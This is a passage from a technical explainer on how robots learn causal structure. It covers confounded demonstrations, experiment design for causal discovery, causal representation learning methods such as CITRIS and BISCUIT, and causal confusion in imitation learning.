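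After the repair, one of the models wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful runs in the simulated test, up from 31%. The altered demonstrations widened the gap between the model's scores for successful and failed actions to 0.124, compared with 0.014 for the same number of failures from a robot policy's own attempts. An altered demonstration has the same starting point as a success, so the two differ in little besides the action, as in a controlled experiment.

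### Using demonstrations with hidden information

The simplest way to correct for confounded demonstrations is to record what the operator sensed. If the log included the glove's signal and the signal showed which boxes were slippery, the adjustment formula would give the correct 16% and 32.5% from the operator's lifts alone. Motor torque might provide some of the same information, but only if it registers the slip before the operator chooses a grip.

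Even when nobody recorded the information the operator used, the log still limits what each grip's drop rate could be. Gasse and colleagues derive such limits for whole sequences of actions, but a single grip is simpler. The operator gripped half of the boxes hard and dropped 27.2% of that half, so gripping every box hard would drop at least 13.6% of them. The log contains no hard grips on the other half, so a hard grip might drop none of those boxes or all of them. The drop rate for hard grips therefore lies between 13.6% and 63.6%, and the same reasoning puts soft grips between 5.25% and 55.25%. These ranges overlap, so the log can't show which grip is better, but it can correct a small experiment. If the robot tried ten hard grips and dropped nothing, a large log would still rule out any rate below 13.6%.

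Gasse and colleagues' own method uses these limits without calculating them. It fits one model to the demonstrations and the robot's own trials together:

1. The model contains a hidden variable for whatever the demonstrator knew, although nobody labels its values.
2. The rules for how the world responds to an action are the same in both sets of data.
3. The demonstrator's choices may depend on the hidden variable, but the robot's own choices may not.
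4. To predict the effect of an action, the model averages over the hidden variable given the robot's history.

They tested it on the door and on a game where a player must work out which of two doors hides a tiger. With 512 demonstrations from a good but imperfect player, the method needed fewer trials of its own than a learner that ignored the demonstrations or one that pooled them with its own trials as if the two were equivalent. When the demonstrator acted at random, simple pooling did as well or better, since there was no confounding to correct. A later version, *Using Confounded Data in Latent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also reports that naive use of confounded demonstrations made learning from the robot's own trials less efficient. All of these experiments were synthetic, and the method assumes that the demonstrator and the robot face the same mix of situations, so even the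 limits would be wrong if the operator's boxes came from a wetter warehouse.

Other methods try to recover the hidden variable from its traces. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning* (2022) proposes that the learner first explore by itself, learning to infer the hidden variable from what happens, then apply this to the expert's recordings. A robot might learn from its own lifts that slippery boxes shift slightly in the gripper, then look for the same shift in the operator's data. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) instead corrects the estimates using recorded variables related to the hidden one, assuming they carry enough information about it. Neither approach can help if the log contains no trace of a box's slipperiness.

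## Choosing experiments to recover causal structure

A robot that chooses its actions at random can learn what those actions do. To recover a whole causal graph, it also has to decide which variables to act on, and it can rarely try every combination.

### Two levers on a box

Suppose a robot watches a person operate a box with two levers, A and B, which always go up and down together. If nothing else connects them, either A moves B or B moves A, and the robot can't tell which by watching more. So it tosses a coin to decide whether to set A up or down, and repeats this twenty times. If B follows every time, A moves B. If B stays put, then B normally moves A, and the robot has overridden that influence by setting A itself.

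A robot that hadn't watched first could not draw that last conclusion, since B would also stay put if the levers had no connection. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, use this to work out what each experiment reveals about a pair of variables. An experiment that randomises only one of them shows whether it directly affects the other. An experiment that randomises neither shows whether they are directly linked, but not in which direction. An experiment that randomises both shows nothing about that pair. Every pair therefore needs either one experiment that randomises one variable and one that randomises neither, or one that randomises only the first variable and one that randomises only the second.

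These rules assume that no hidden cause moves both levers. If the person had moved A with one hand and B with the other, the robot would see B stay put and wrongly conclude that B moves A. Randomising B as well would expose the mistake.

### How many experiments are enough

If the robot can set only one variable at a time, N − 1 experiments are enough to find any causal graph with N variables, as long as N is at least three. The robot randomises every variable except the last, one per experiment. This tests each pair of those variables in both directions. For a pair that includes the last variable, the robot randomises the other variable in one experiment and observes the pair with neither randomised in the rest.

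If the robot can randomise many variables at once, each by its own coin toss, the number falls to log₂(N) + 1, with the logarithm rounded down. For eight variables that is four experiments instead of seven:

| Experiment | Variables the robot randomises |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 7, 8 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| 4 | None |

The first experiment splits the variables into two halves, and the next two split each group in half again. After three experiments, every pair has been on opposite sides of a split at least once, with variables 3 and 4, for example, separated in experiment 3. But the robot has set variable 8 every time, so it has never seen what normally affects that variable. If 8 has no effect on 3, then either 3 affects 8 or they have no direct link. The robot can settle this in experiment 4 by watching without setting any variables. With only seven variables, it could leave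 out variable 8 and stop after three experiments.

Randomising several variables at once reduces the number of experiments needed, and the reduction grows quickly with the number of variables. For a thousand variables, a robot would need 999 experiments if it randomised one variable at a time, but only ten if it could randomise about half of them at once. Robots usually can't manipulate that many variables together. If a robot can randomise only two at a time, Eberhardt and colleagues' formula gives five experiments for eight variables.

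An "experiment" here is one set-up, which may need hundreds of trials before the robot can tell a weak effect from noise. The counts also assume that there are no hidden common causes, that there are no feedback loops (which the cruise controller violates), that nothing affects which cases get recorded, and that the data correctly show every independence in the graph. Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that, when there are hidden common causes, N experiments on single variables are always enough, as are 2 log₂(N) experiments on many variables at once. For eight variables, that would be eight or six experiments.

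### When a clever choice helps

These numbers are worst cases for a robot that starts with no knowledge. A robot with a log can do better if it picks its experiments well. In a chain or fork where X and Y each link only to Z, a log leaves three possible graphs: X → Z → Y, Y → Z → X, and X ← Z → Y. Eberhardt (2012), in *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery*, points out that randomising Z always tells them apart, because Z then stays related to Y alone, to X alone, or to both, respectively.

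Randomising X is a worse choice than randomising Z. If the graph is X → Z → Y, both Z and Y respond, which identifies the graph. Otherwise neither responds, and two graphs remain possible. If all three graphs are equally likely, randomising Z yields 1.58 bits of information, while randomising X yields 0.92 bits on average.

The difference is larger in longer chains. Suppose a robot can tell from its log that eight variables form a single chain with no colliders, but not where the chain starts. If it tests the variables in order from one end, it might need seven experiments. If it always tests near the middle of the part that could still contain the origin, each result shows which side the origin is on, so three are enough. If it can randomise every second variable at once, it needs only one experiment, because each link then has exactly one randomised end.

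Choosing experiments carefully helps least when every variable links directly to every other. Logged observations then can't determine the direction of any link, and each experiment on a single variable may show only that that variable affects none of the others still in question. Eberhardt and colleagues report that no strategy can guarantee recovering the causal structure of N variables in fewer than N − 1 single-variable experiments, even one that uses each result to choose the next.

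Choosing experiments carefully also matters less when trials are quick to run. In *Learning Low-Level Causal Relations using a Simulated Robotic Arm*, Cibula, Kerzel and Farkaš (2024) had a simulated seven-joint arm make 500,000 random movements. A network trained on the results predicted the position of the arm's tip to within 7 mm on average. A physical arm making one movement a second would need almost six days to make that many.

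### The loop of active discovery

**Active discovery** means using each result to choose the next experiment. It usually works like this:

1. List the causal graphs that fit what the robot already knows, and give each one a probability.
2. For each variable the robot could set, and each value it could choose, work out what every graph predicts.
3. Pick the variable and value with the highest expected information gain, the same measure that researchers apply to people's tests on blicket machines.
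4. Carry out the action, and record which variable the robot set.
5. Multiply each graph's probability by how likely that graph made the result, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
6. Stop when one graph is clearly ahead, or when no available action would separate those that remain.

When a robot chooses an experiment, the value it gives a variable matters as much as which variable it changes. Suppose a delivery robot thinks it equally likely that load does or doesn't affect its speed. If it adds 100 grams, the probability of a slow trip might be 12% if load matters and 10% if it doesn't. One slow trip would then raise the probability that load matters from 50% to only about 55%. If it adds 10 kilograms, the probabilities of a slow trip might be 90% and 10%, and one slow trip would raise the probability that load matters to 90%.

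The second step takes a lot of computation when many graphs are still possible, so programs use approximations. Eberhardt's algorithm uses only the pattern of unresolved links, without predicting results. It finds the largest groups in which every variable links to every other, and randomises about half of the variables in each group.

### Physical robots that choose their tests

Jake Brawer and colleagues programmed the Baxter robot with the hoe, which ran its own experiment to determine the causal directions that its demonstrations did not establish, though the researchers chose the variables.

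Uhde, Berberich and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Relationships of Object Properties and Affordances Through Human Demonstrations*, had a PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels, learn which properties an object needs for the robot to carry, place, stack or insert it. A person first used a virtual-reality headset to control the robot as it handled some toys. The robot then listed every rule that fitted these demonstrations, several hundred for each action. The demonstrations alone could not narrow the list much, because people rarely attempt something they know will fail.

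Suppose four equally likely rules remain for carrying. The object must be:

- light or medium in weight, and small or medium in size
- light and small
- light and medium-sized
- light, whatever its size

Trying a heavy object would teach the robot nothing, since all four rules predict failure. A light, medium-sized object is a better test because three of the rules predict success and one predicts failure, so the robot gains 0.81 bits of information on average. If the robot fails to carry it, only the "light and small" rule remains.

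The robot tested the most informative of the objects in front of it and used its grippers' force sensors to judge whether it had succeeded. Compared with learning from demonstrations alone, experimenting reduced its uncertainty about the rules by 72% and improved its predictions about objects in three new settings by an average of 47%. These figures compare experimenting with not experimenting, so they don't show how much of the gain came from choosing the tests well.

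Uhde and colleagues supplied the property categories, such as weight and size, and they treat picking up a light object as an intervention on weight. But the robot only selects an object and leaves its weight unchanged. If the light toys also happen to be the rough ones, and roughness isn't a listed property, the robot will attribute a good grip to low weight.

### Finding out what a policy needs to know

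A robot that stacks one block on another doesn't need a graph of everything on the table. It needs to know which variables its action depends on. Lee, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Reasoning in Simulation for Structure and Transfer Learning of Robot Manipulation*, built a method called CREST that finds them by experimenting in a rough, fast simulator:

1. Create a random scene and find movements that solve the task in it.
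2. Change one variable, such as the height of a block, and leave everything else alone.
3. Repeat exactly the same movements. If they now fail, the variable matters.
4. For each variable that matters, solve the changed scene again and look for the smallest change to the movements that works. This shows which part of the movement depends on which variable.
5. Train a policy that receives only the variables that matter.

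With ten blocks on the table, each described by its position, rotation, height and colour, the policy would normally receive 70 numbers. CREST kept five: the positions of the two blocks involved and the height of the lower one. It also found that the height affects only how far the arm must lift, while the positions affect only its horizontal movement.

To test whether this helped, the researchers trained policies on half of the colour range and then moved them to a more detailed simulator with colours from the other half. They trained each kind of policy ten times. The policy that saw everything worked immediately in 4 of the 10 runs with familiar colours, but in none with new colours. The policy with five inputs worked in 7 runs with familiar colours and 6 with new ones. A version that also used the results of step 4 worked in 10 and 9 runs, respectively.

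They then tried each policy ten times on a physical Franka Panda arm, with ten blocks on the table. The all-input policy stacked the block once, the five-input policy stacked it 4 times, and the version that used step 4 stacked it 6 times. A policy given the correct solution stacked it all ten times. The difference between 1 and 4 could easily be chance, but the difference between 1 and 6 is harder to attribute to chance.

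Dividing up the inputs did not always help. In a simulated crate-opening task, CREST reduced 80 inputs to 6. The policy with those 6 inputs adapted to the detailed simulator in 7 rounds of training, compared with 12 for the policy with all 80. But the version that also divided up the 6 inputs needed 14 rounds.

CREST tests every variable in turn, in a fixed order. Changing the colours of all ten blocks at once would rule out 30 colour variables in a single test if the movements still worked. Testing one variable at a time can also miss variables that matter only together, much as testing single objects fails to reveal an AND rule. Lee and colleagues supplied the list of variables, and they assume that the simulator includes everything that will vary in reality. If dark blocks cause errors with the real camera but not in the simulator, CREST will wrongly discard colour.

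Which variables matter can depend on how the robot does the task. Suppose a robot has to push a 1 cm peg into a 1.3 cm hole, but knows the hole's position only roughly. Pushing straight down works 34% of the time. The robot can also slide the peg against any of the four walls around the hole to find its place. If it uses the left wall, only that wall's position matters.

For this reason, *SCALE* (Lee, Vats and colleagues, 2023) extends CREST to learn several skills for one task. It solves the task in many random scenes and runs CREST on each. It then groups the scenes in which the same variables mattered and trains a separate skill on each group. It also learns where each skill is likely to work, so the robot can choose between them.

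In the peg task, SCALE found five skills. Four each relied on the distance to a different wall, and the fifth used none of the wall positions. Together they solved 96% of 256 simulated tasks. A single policy given all eight wall coordinates solved 63%, as did one given only the coordinate that CREST picked most often. In block stacking, where one method suits nearly every scene, the gain was much smaller. SCALE solved 90%, against 86% and 90% for the single policies.

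The researchers again supplied the variables and assumed that the simulator could change each one separately. They report that SCALE's stacking skills did better than the alternatives on a physical Panda arm, but they tested the peg skills only in simulation.

In *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), a model trained on images and text generates a list of tool features that might matter. For a hooked stick, these might include its length and the angle of the hook. A shape-editing program then makes altered versions of the tool, and the robot tries them in simulation. The method uses the features that changed the result to find a substitute among other objects. The simulated trials can rule out a listed feature that doesn't matter, but they can't test one that the model left out.

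### Stopping a chain reaction

The causal structure of some systems is much easier to recover than the general counts suggest. *Causal Discovery in Action* (Panayiotou and Şimşek, 2026) studies contraptions in which, for example, a ball knocks over a domino, the domino presses a button, and the button releases another ball. The method holds one object still, starts the contraption and records which objects move. Any object that doesn't move while object A is held must come after A. If holding A keeps both B and C still, and holding B also keeps C still, then the order is A → B → C, and the method removes the direct arrow from A to C.

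The method allows for misfires, such as a domino that falls short. Suppose an unrelated object moves in 60% of the runs in which A is held. The chance that it stays still by accident is 40% in one run but about 1% in all of five runs, so repeated runs soon eliminate false links.

The researchers tested this on six simulated contraptions, shifting every object slightly at random before each run. They looked for the smallest number of times they had to hold each object to recover the exact graph in at least 95 of 100 repeats. These are the results with the largest shifts they tried:

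| Objects | Times each object was held | Average wrong links | Average wrong links, best observational method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.07 | 2.57 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.02 | 5.55 |
| 13 | 2 | 0.02 | 4.95 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.03 | 7.00 |
| 24 | 2 | 0.09 | 11.00 |

The observational methods inferred links from collisions or from the order of events. Even with perfect information about both, they got 11 links wrong in the largest contraption, which had 23 links to find. A button can release a distant ball without colliding with it, and pressing two buttons together leaves the order of events unclear.

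A more regular set-up didn't always need fewer tests. With smaller shifts, the four-object chain needed three or four tests per object. This is probably because every run also gives evidence about the objects nobody held, and a small contraption produces fewer runs per round.

In each round, every object was held once, in random order. The researchers suggest choosing the next object based on earlier results, but this would reduce the number of tests only modestly. In a straight chain of 16 objects that never misfires, holding one object splits the others into those before it and those after it, so skipping any object whose place is already clear would reduce the average number of tests from 16 to about 10.

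The method owes much of its success to the assumption that each object has exactly one trigger. If either of two balls could press a button, holding one still would change nothing, and the method would miss both links. The researchers note that objects with several triggers would require holding sets of objects still, and the number of possible sets grows quickly. The study used no robot, and the simulator supplied the list of objects and a perfect record of which ones moved.

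### CausalWorld

A policy that works in its training scene may rely on features that matter to the task or on features that merely happened to be there. To tell which, researchers need to change one feature of the scene at a time. *CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) is a simulated benchmark built for this, in which a three-fingered robot arranges blocks to fill a target shape and is scored on the fraction of the shape they fill. Its eight families of tasks range from pushing one block across the floor to building a structure whose middle layers the robot has to design itself.

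The researchers chose the variables, and a user or the learning program can set any of them, even in the middle of a task. They include the size, mass, colour and position of the blocks, the weight of the robot's fingers, gravity, friction and the target shape. Most have two separate ranges, one for training and one for testing:

| Variable | Range A | Range B |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity (m/s²) | 7 to 10 | 4 to 7 |
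| Floor friction | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Block mass | 15 to 45 g | 45 to 100 g |
| Block width | 5.5 to 7.5 cm | 7.5 to 9.5 cm |

An engineer can train a policy with every variable in range A, then test it with only the block mass moved to range B. Any drop in the score is due to the change in mass.

In the original tests, Ahmed and colleagues trained 180 policies with three standard reinforcement learning methods, which learned to push, pick up and place one block but not to stack two. Policies trained to push a block to one target did well from new starting positions but poorly with new targets, while those trained on varied targets handled both. When every variable changed at once during training, the policies learned almost nothing, even after 100 million steps. One possible reason is that they couldn't observe the variables that had changed, and no single way of pushing suits every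 combination of mass and friction.

These results are from 2020 and measure how well policies perform when the environment changes. A high score doesn't show that a policy has learned a causal graph. Researchers can build the real three-fingered robot for about $5,000, but it can't make every change the benchmark allows. It can push a block to a new position, but it can't change gravity or the floor's friction to test their effects.

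## Where the variables and the prior knowledge come from

In nearly every study so far, people chose the variables. Engineers gave CREST a list of block heights and colours, and Castri and colleagues computed walking speed and collision risk before running any discovery algorithm. A camera supplies only pixel values, and even a 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 of them, none of which is the height of a block. Moving the block changes hundreds of these values at once, and a robot can't change one pixel without changing others. *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes finding the variables and the causal graph together as a central goal for research on AI and causality.

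The simplest solution is still for people to pick the variables, but this takes some care. *What-If World* (2026), a benchmark of driving and robot scenes, kept a candidate variable only if it had a real physical mechanism behind it, applied to both kinds of scene, and could be changed while everything else stayed fixed. One of its variables is the arrangement of obstacles, where a single misplaced cone can cause a collision.

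### Why watching is not enough

**Causal representation learning** means learning the variables themselves from raw data such as images, usually along with the causal graph that connects them.

Suppose a camera watches a ball drift around a table, and a network compresses each image into two numbers. An engineer would like these to be the ball's left-right position x and its forward-back position y. Suppose also that x and y vary independently, each following a bell-shaped curve of the same width. Now take the ball's position along the two diagonals instead:

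u = (x + y) / √2 and v = (x − y) / √2

The variables u and v also vary independently and follow bell-shaped curves of the same width. They determine the image as fully as x and y do, so more video won't help the network choose between the two descriptions. In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues state the general result that observation alone can't recover high-level causal variables from data such as pixels.

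A learner can settle the question by acting. Suppose a motor sometimes shifts the ball to the left or right, and the learner knows that the motor acts on a single variable. The shift changes only one of x and y but changes both u and v, so the description in terms of u and v must be wrong.

*CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar ball to show when this fails. If every intervention changes both of two variables or neither, there are systems in which no method can separate them. A robot that always lifts a cup with its lid on can't learn from lifting that the cup and the lid are two objects.

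Brehmer and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner can identify causal variables from pairs of images taken before and after random interventions, without being told what each intervention changed.

### CITRIS

CITRIS learns from video in which every frame comes with a list of flags that record which variables someone has just intervened on. It doesn't need to know the new values. It works like this:

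1. An encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers, with more numbers than there are variables.
2. The method assigns each number to one of the variables or to a leftover group. It learns this assignment during training, so a variable such as position can take up several numbers.
3. It predicts the numbers for the next frame from those for the current one. To predict the numbers that belong to one variable, it can use everything in the current frame but only that variable's own flag.
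4. Training improves these predictions and also the network's ability to redraw each frame from its numbers.
5. A small extra network tries to work out the flags from each group of numbers. Training uses it to make each group informative about its own flag and no other.

Most of the separation happens in the third step. Suppose the numbers for an object's colour also encoded part of its rotation. When someone spun the object, that part would jump, but the colour flag would not indicate the change, so the prediction would be poor. Moving that part to the rotation group fixes this.

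CITRIS finds only what the interventions change. In another of Lippe and colleagues' examples, a ball sits in one of two boxes, and each intervention moves it to the same spot in the other box. CITRIS learns "which box" as a variable and puts the position within the box in the leftover group. This is a reasonable way for a robot to define variables, since it separates what the robot can control from what it can't.

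The proof also requires that no variable's flags determine another's. For this, four kinds of action are enough for seven variables, if one changes nothing and the other three each change a different set of four variables.

Lippe and colleagues tested CITRIS on computer-generated images of objects under a spotlight. The seven variables were the object's position, rotation and shape, the spotlight's rotation, and the colours of the object, the background and the spotlight. At each step, each variable had a 10% chance of being intervened on. The table shows how well each group of numbers predicted its own variable (ideally 1) and, after the slash, how well it predicted the other variables (ideally 0).

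| Method | Teapot only | Seven shapes |
|---|---|---|
| SlowVAE, without flags | 0.65 / 0.20 | 0.61 / 0.23 |
| iVAE*, with flags but no flag tied to a group | 0.78 / 0.21 | 0.80 / 0.29 |
| CITRIS | 0.96 / 0.02 | 0.89 / 0.10 |
| CITRIS on top of an already trained image network | 0.98 / 0.01 | 0.98 / 0.04 |

When the last version trained on interventions with only five of the shapes, it still scored 0.94 on the other two.

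These results depend on conditions that are hard to meet in a kitchen. Each image has to determine every variable, so a cup can't be hidden behind a box. Causes also have to act from one frame to the next, but a lamp can come on in the same frame that someone presses its switch. According to the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), an extension called iCITRIS allows effects within a frame, but for every pair of variables it needs an intervention on exactly one of the two. The flags are the hardest condition to meet, because a robot knows what command it sent to its arm but not which objects the arm then affected.

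### BISCUIT

*BISCUIT* (Lippe et al., 2023) removed the need for flags. Its method needs the video and a record of what the robot did, such as where it moved its hand. It assumes that each variable follows one rule while the robot is interacting with it and another the rest of the time. A moving ball, for instance, rolls on until the robot's arm hits it.

1. An encoder turns each frame into a set of variables, as in CITRIS.
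2. For each variable, a small network takes the robot's action and the previous frame and outputs 1 if the robot is interacting with that variable and 0 if it isn't.
3. The method predicts the variable's next value from the previous frame and that 0 or 1.
4. Training adjusts all of these parts together until the predictions are good.

Without a label for the button press, the method has to detect that one part of the scene changes in an unusual way whenever the robot's hand is in a certain place, and treating that part as a separate variable makes it easier to predict.

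The *BISCUIT UAI Poster* lists two main assumptions. Each variable must have its own pattern of interactions, which rules out the cup that always moves with its lid. Each variable's behaviour must also change enough, either when the robot interacts with it or over time. The idea of two rules fits pressing a button or opening a door better than pushing a block at many different speeds, because the 0 or 1 doesn't record the speed.

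Lippe et al. report that BISCUIT identified the variables accurately on three datasets inspired by robotics and also worked in complex, realistic environments. The robots and scenes were simulated.

### The same idea with a real camera

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three methods on photographs from the light tunnel, one of the causal chambers with known causes. The true variables were the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two polarisers. This should be an easy case, because different settings always produce different images and an ordinary network trained with labels could read all five settings reliably.

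None of the three methods, the third of which was CITRIS, consistently recovered the settings. The first received 60,000 images, including some from interventions on each variable. Its variables had an average correlation of only 0.29 with the true ones, and its graphs averaged 7.6 errors. Five training runs from different random starting points produced very different graphs. The second could not separate the two polariser angles, even when it also had a sensor reading that matched one of them almost perfectly.

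Gamella and colleagues then replaced the photographs with simulated images of the same settings. The first method's correlation rose to 0.89 and its errors fell to 2. The simulator left out lamp flicker and camera noise, which the method's assumptions don't allow for. The other two methods also failed on the simulated images, so noise was not their only problem. The researchers used the original code, after checking it on data like that in the original papers.

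One response is to do without separate variables. *Zeva* (2026), a system for robot manipulation, turns the current image features, the controls the robot has just carried out and the change that followed into two sets of numbers. One set represents progress through the task, and the other represents how the scene responds to the robot. The system learns them partly by predicting how the image will change. These numbers may help a policy, but they don't correspond to named variables, so an engineer couldn't use them to work out what would happen if only the friction changed.

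### Intervene, Calibrate, Discover

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, took the opposite approach and named the variables in advance. Their main test scene has a pusher, four dominoes, a bell and a lamp, which form a chain of seven variables. The learner knows what the variables are but not which affects which. It works in four stages:

1. A network trains on 6,000 images, each labelled with the value of every variable, and learns to read those values from an image.
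2. The environment sets each variable in turn to known values, which gives 896 more images. The method uses them to correct the network's readings.
3. A version of the PC algorithm takes the readings from the original images and finds which variables have a direct link.
4. The learner sets variables at random and checks which of their neighbours respond, which gives the links a direction.

The second stage matters because a reading and a setting may not use the same scale. Suppose the network reads a tilt of 20° as 17°, and the next domino falls only when the true tilt reaches 20°. A model trained on the readings would learn that the domino falls at 17°, so it would wrongly predict a fall if the tilt were set to 18°. Ding and colleagues fit a separate curve for each variable to convert readings into settings. Each curve always rises, so the method can also convert settings back into readings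 to draw the predicted scene.

For the domino scene, the third stage found all six links but, because the scene is a chain, none of their directions. Ding and colleagues then compared three ways of collecting more data, with three training runs for each:

| New data | New records in each run | Links left without a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Set variables in a fixed rota | 1,800, 1,800, 1,800 | 0 |
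| Set the variable with the most undirected links | 1,800, 3,600, 3,600 | 0 |
| More images without interventions | 1,800 or 3,600 | 6 |

Both kinds of intervention recovered the true graph in every run, while the same number of extra observations didn't direct a single link.

Choosing the target did no better than following the rota. The rota happened to start with the pusher, the first variable in the chain. This helped because once the learner knows the direction of the link between the pusher and the first domino, it can work out the other five, since the data have already ruled out colliders. The targeted method looked for the variable with the most undirected links, but the five variables in the middle of the chain all had two, so it chose the lowest-numbered one, the first domino. The second domino responds to the first, but the learner must also establish that the pusher doesn't.

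This can be difficult when the learner has only images. In a repeat of the experiment with new samples, one targeted run measured a correlation of about 0.15 between the first domino and the pusher, just above the threshold for a response. The run used all 10,800 records it was allowed and still left that link undirected. Chance would rarely produce a correlation above 0.05 with 1,800 independent records, so the network's reading of the pusher was probably picking up something from the domino's part of the image. Choosing variables at random and choosing them by rota both succeeded in all three runs of the repeat.

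Calibration reduced the average error in the readings by 42%, but it reduced the error in predicted effects on other variables by only 9% for ordinary settings and 5% for extreme ones. For both kinds of setting, the predictions got worse in one of the three runs. A straight-line correction did slightly better than the curves for ordinary settings. In a test with simulated gears, calibration made the average prediction worse. It also didn't help to find the graph, which was the same with and without calibration in the matched tests.

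The whole study took place in simulation. In the main domino scene, equations determined what each domino did and a program drew the result, so there was no real contact between the dominoes. The method also needs the true value of every variable in its training images, and a robot in a new kitchen wouldn't have those values.

### What a score of 0.276 means

Ding and colleagues also ran the system on seven other tasks, including CausalWorld, the simulated three-fingered robot. They scored the graphs by **AUPRC**, the area under the precision–recall curve. A method gives each possible arrow a confidence score, and arrows are accepted in order from most to least confident. Precision is the share of accepted arrows that are real, and recall is the share of real arrows that have been accepted. AUPRC is roughly the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 1.

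Suppose the three real arrows rank first, third and sixth. Precision is 1/1 at the first real arrow, 2/3 at the second and 3/6 at the third, for an average of 0.72. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking scores about the share of possible arrows that are real, which for the domino chain is 6 out of 42, or 0.14.

The system scored 0.276 on CausalWorld, meaning that on average only about 28% of the arrows ranked at or above each real arrow were real. Two earlier methods scored 0.013 and 0.007. Ding and colleagues don't report which variables or which CausalWorld task they used, so it isn't clear what a random ranking would have scored. The system did much better on simulated physical dominoes (0.982) and a simplified pick-and-place task (0.862), and found the exact graph in both. It scored 0.242 on images of a spring.

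### Knowledge the robot starts with

Anyone looking at a picture of the domino scene could direct all six arrows without testing anything, because people know what dominoes do. The 1,800 interventions replaced knowledge that most children have. A robot could get such knowledge from its engineers, a physics simulator or a language model.

Engineers can rule out arrows in a causal graph before the robot collects any data, for example by stating that a lamp can't push a domino. This is reliable for machines they built, but they can't do it for every object in every home.

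A physics simulator contains the rules by which one variable affects another, so a robot can set any variable in it and see the result, as CREST did. But those rules are assumptions about the world, and errors in them may not be visible. The simulated light-tunnel images looked realistic, but a method that did well on them failed on the photographs.

Language models learn from text in which people describe what causes what. They can suggest variables and arrows for a scene that no one has modelled, much as a model suggested tool features in the 2026 study of creative tool use. A model that also accepts images might supply some of the labels that Ding and colleagues' method needs. Its estimates of angles or distances would probably be inaccurate, but calibration against known settings could correct scale errors.

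Language models have two weaknesses as a source of causal knowledge. They are biased towards common patterns, such as the OR rule in Samiei and colleagues' tests, and their general knowledge doesn't cover local facts. A robot can learn from text that switches control lamps, but not which switch controls the lamp above a particular workbench.

Even a low error rate for single links can lead to a high error rate for whole graphs. If a model got the direction of each link right 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all six domino links right only 53% of the time. With 20 links, that falls to 12%.

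A robot can treat the suggestions as starting probabilities and test them. When the delivery robot added 10 kilograms, a slow trip was nine times as likely if load affects its speed as if it doesn't, so each slow trip multiplies the odds that load matters by nine. Suppose load does matter and the first three trips are slow:

| Advice the robot starts with | Starting probability that load matters | After one slow trip | After two | After three |
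|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 95% | 99.4% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| None | 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Wrong | 5% | 32% | 81% | 97% |
| Wrong and certain | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The robot makes about one fewer trip with good advice and one or two more with bad advice. Good advice would help more when experiments are slow or risky. But no number of trips can correct advice that the robot treats as certain, so it should always leave some probability for the alternatives.

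The robot also will not plan a test of a variable that the advice leaves out, such as a worn wheel bearing. The only sign of the worn bearing would be that trips with the same load, slope and battery charge keep turning out differently, which ordinary noise can also cause.

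## Why policies learned by imitation mistake correlates for causes

Engineers who train a policy by imitation usually give it everything the robot observes, but extra information can make the policy worse.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known explanation. In its thought experiment, two networks learn to drive from recordings of the same human driver. The first network's images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both learn to predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

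The brake light is an effect of braking, but it also predicts continued braking. If a pedestrian was in the way a moment ago, the driver was probably already braking, which turned on the light. The pedestrian is probably still there, so the driver keeps braking. The situation a moment ago is therefore a common cause of the light and the driver's current action.

### Why good predictions hide the problem

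Suppose the network makes ten decisions a second. Once every 20 seconds a pedestrian steps out and the driver brakes for two seconds. At each decision, the image shows whether the brake was already on. With these invented numbers, 200 decisions look like this:

| Brake light | What the driver does | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Keeps driving | 179 |
| Off | Starts braking | 1 |
| On | Keeps braking | 19 |
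| On | Releases the brake | 1 |

The rule "brake when the light is on" matches the driver in 198 of the 200 decisions, or 99%. Suppose the network can also detect pedestrians but is wrong in 3% of images. The rule "brake when there is a pedestrian" then matches the driver only 97% of the time.

Engineers usually check a policy on held-out data, which are recordings kept back from training. These come from the same driver, so the light predicts braking as well there as in the training data, and the check favours the wrong rule. On the road, the policy's own actions determine whether the light comes on. The light is off at first, so the policy doesn't brake, and the light stays off.

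De Haan and colleagues tested this in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the policy's input, which in the games meant showing it as a number in the corner of the screen. All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. Policies without the extra information approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to get that close or never did. In Pong, the policy with the extra number predicted held-out actions better but played worse.

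They also cite an earlier study by Dequan Wang and colleagues, in which networks learned to drive in a realistic video game. Some networks received the car's recent path and others did not:

| | With recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out data | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The difference in collisions could be due to chance, since the counts varied widely (±5.7 and ±2.6). But the networks that predicted better also drove only about half as far.

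### One policy for every possible set of causes

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to find out which observations the expert was responding to. If the robot's observations consist of n separate numbers, each one either affects the expert's action or doesn't, which gives 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. With 30 numbers there are more than a billion. The method works like this:

1. Train a single network to stand in for all of these policies. At each training step, pick a set of causes at random and replace every number outside it with zero.
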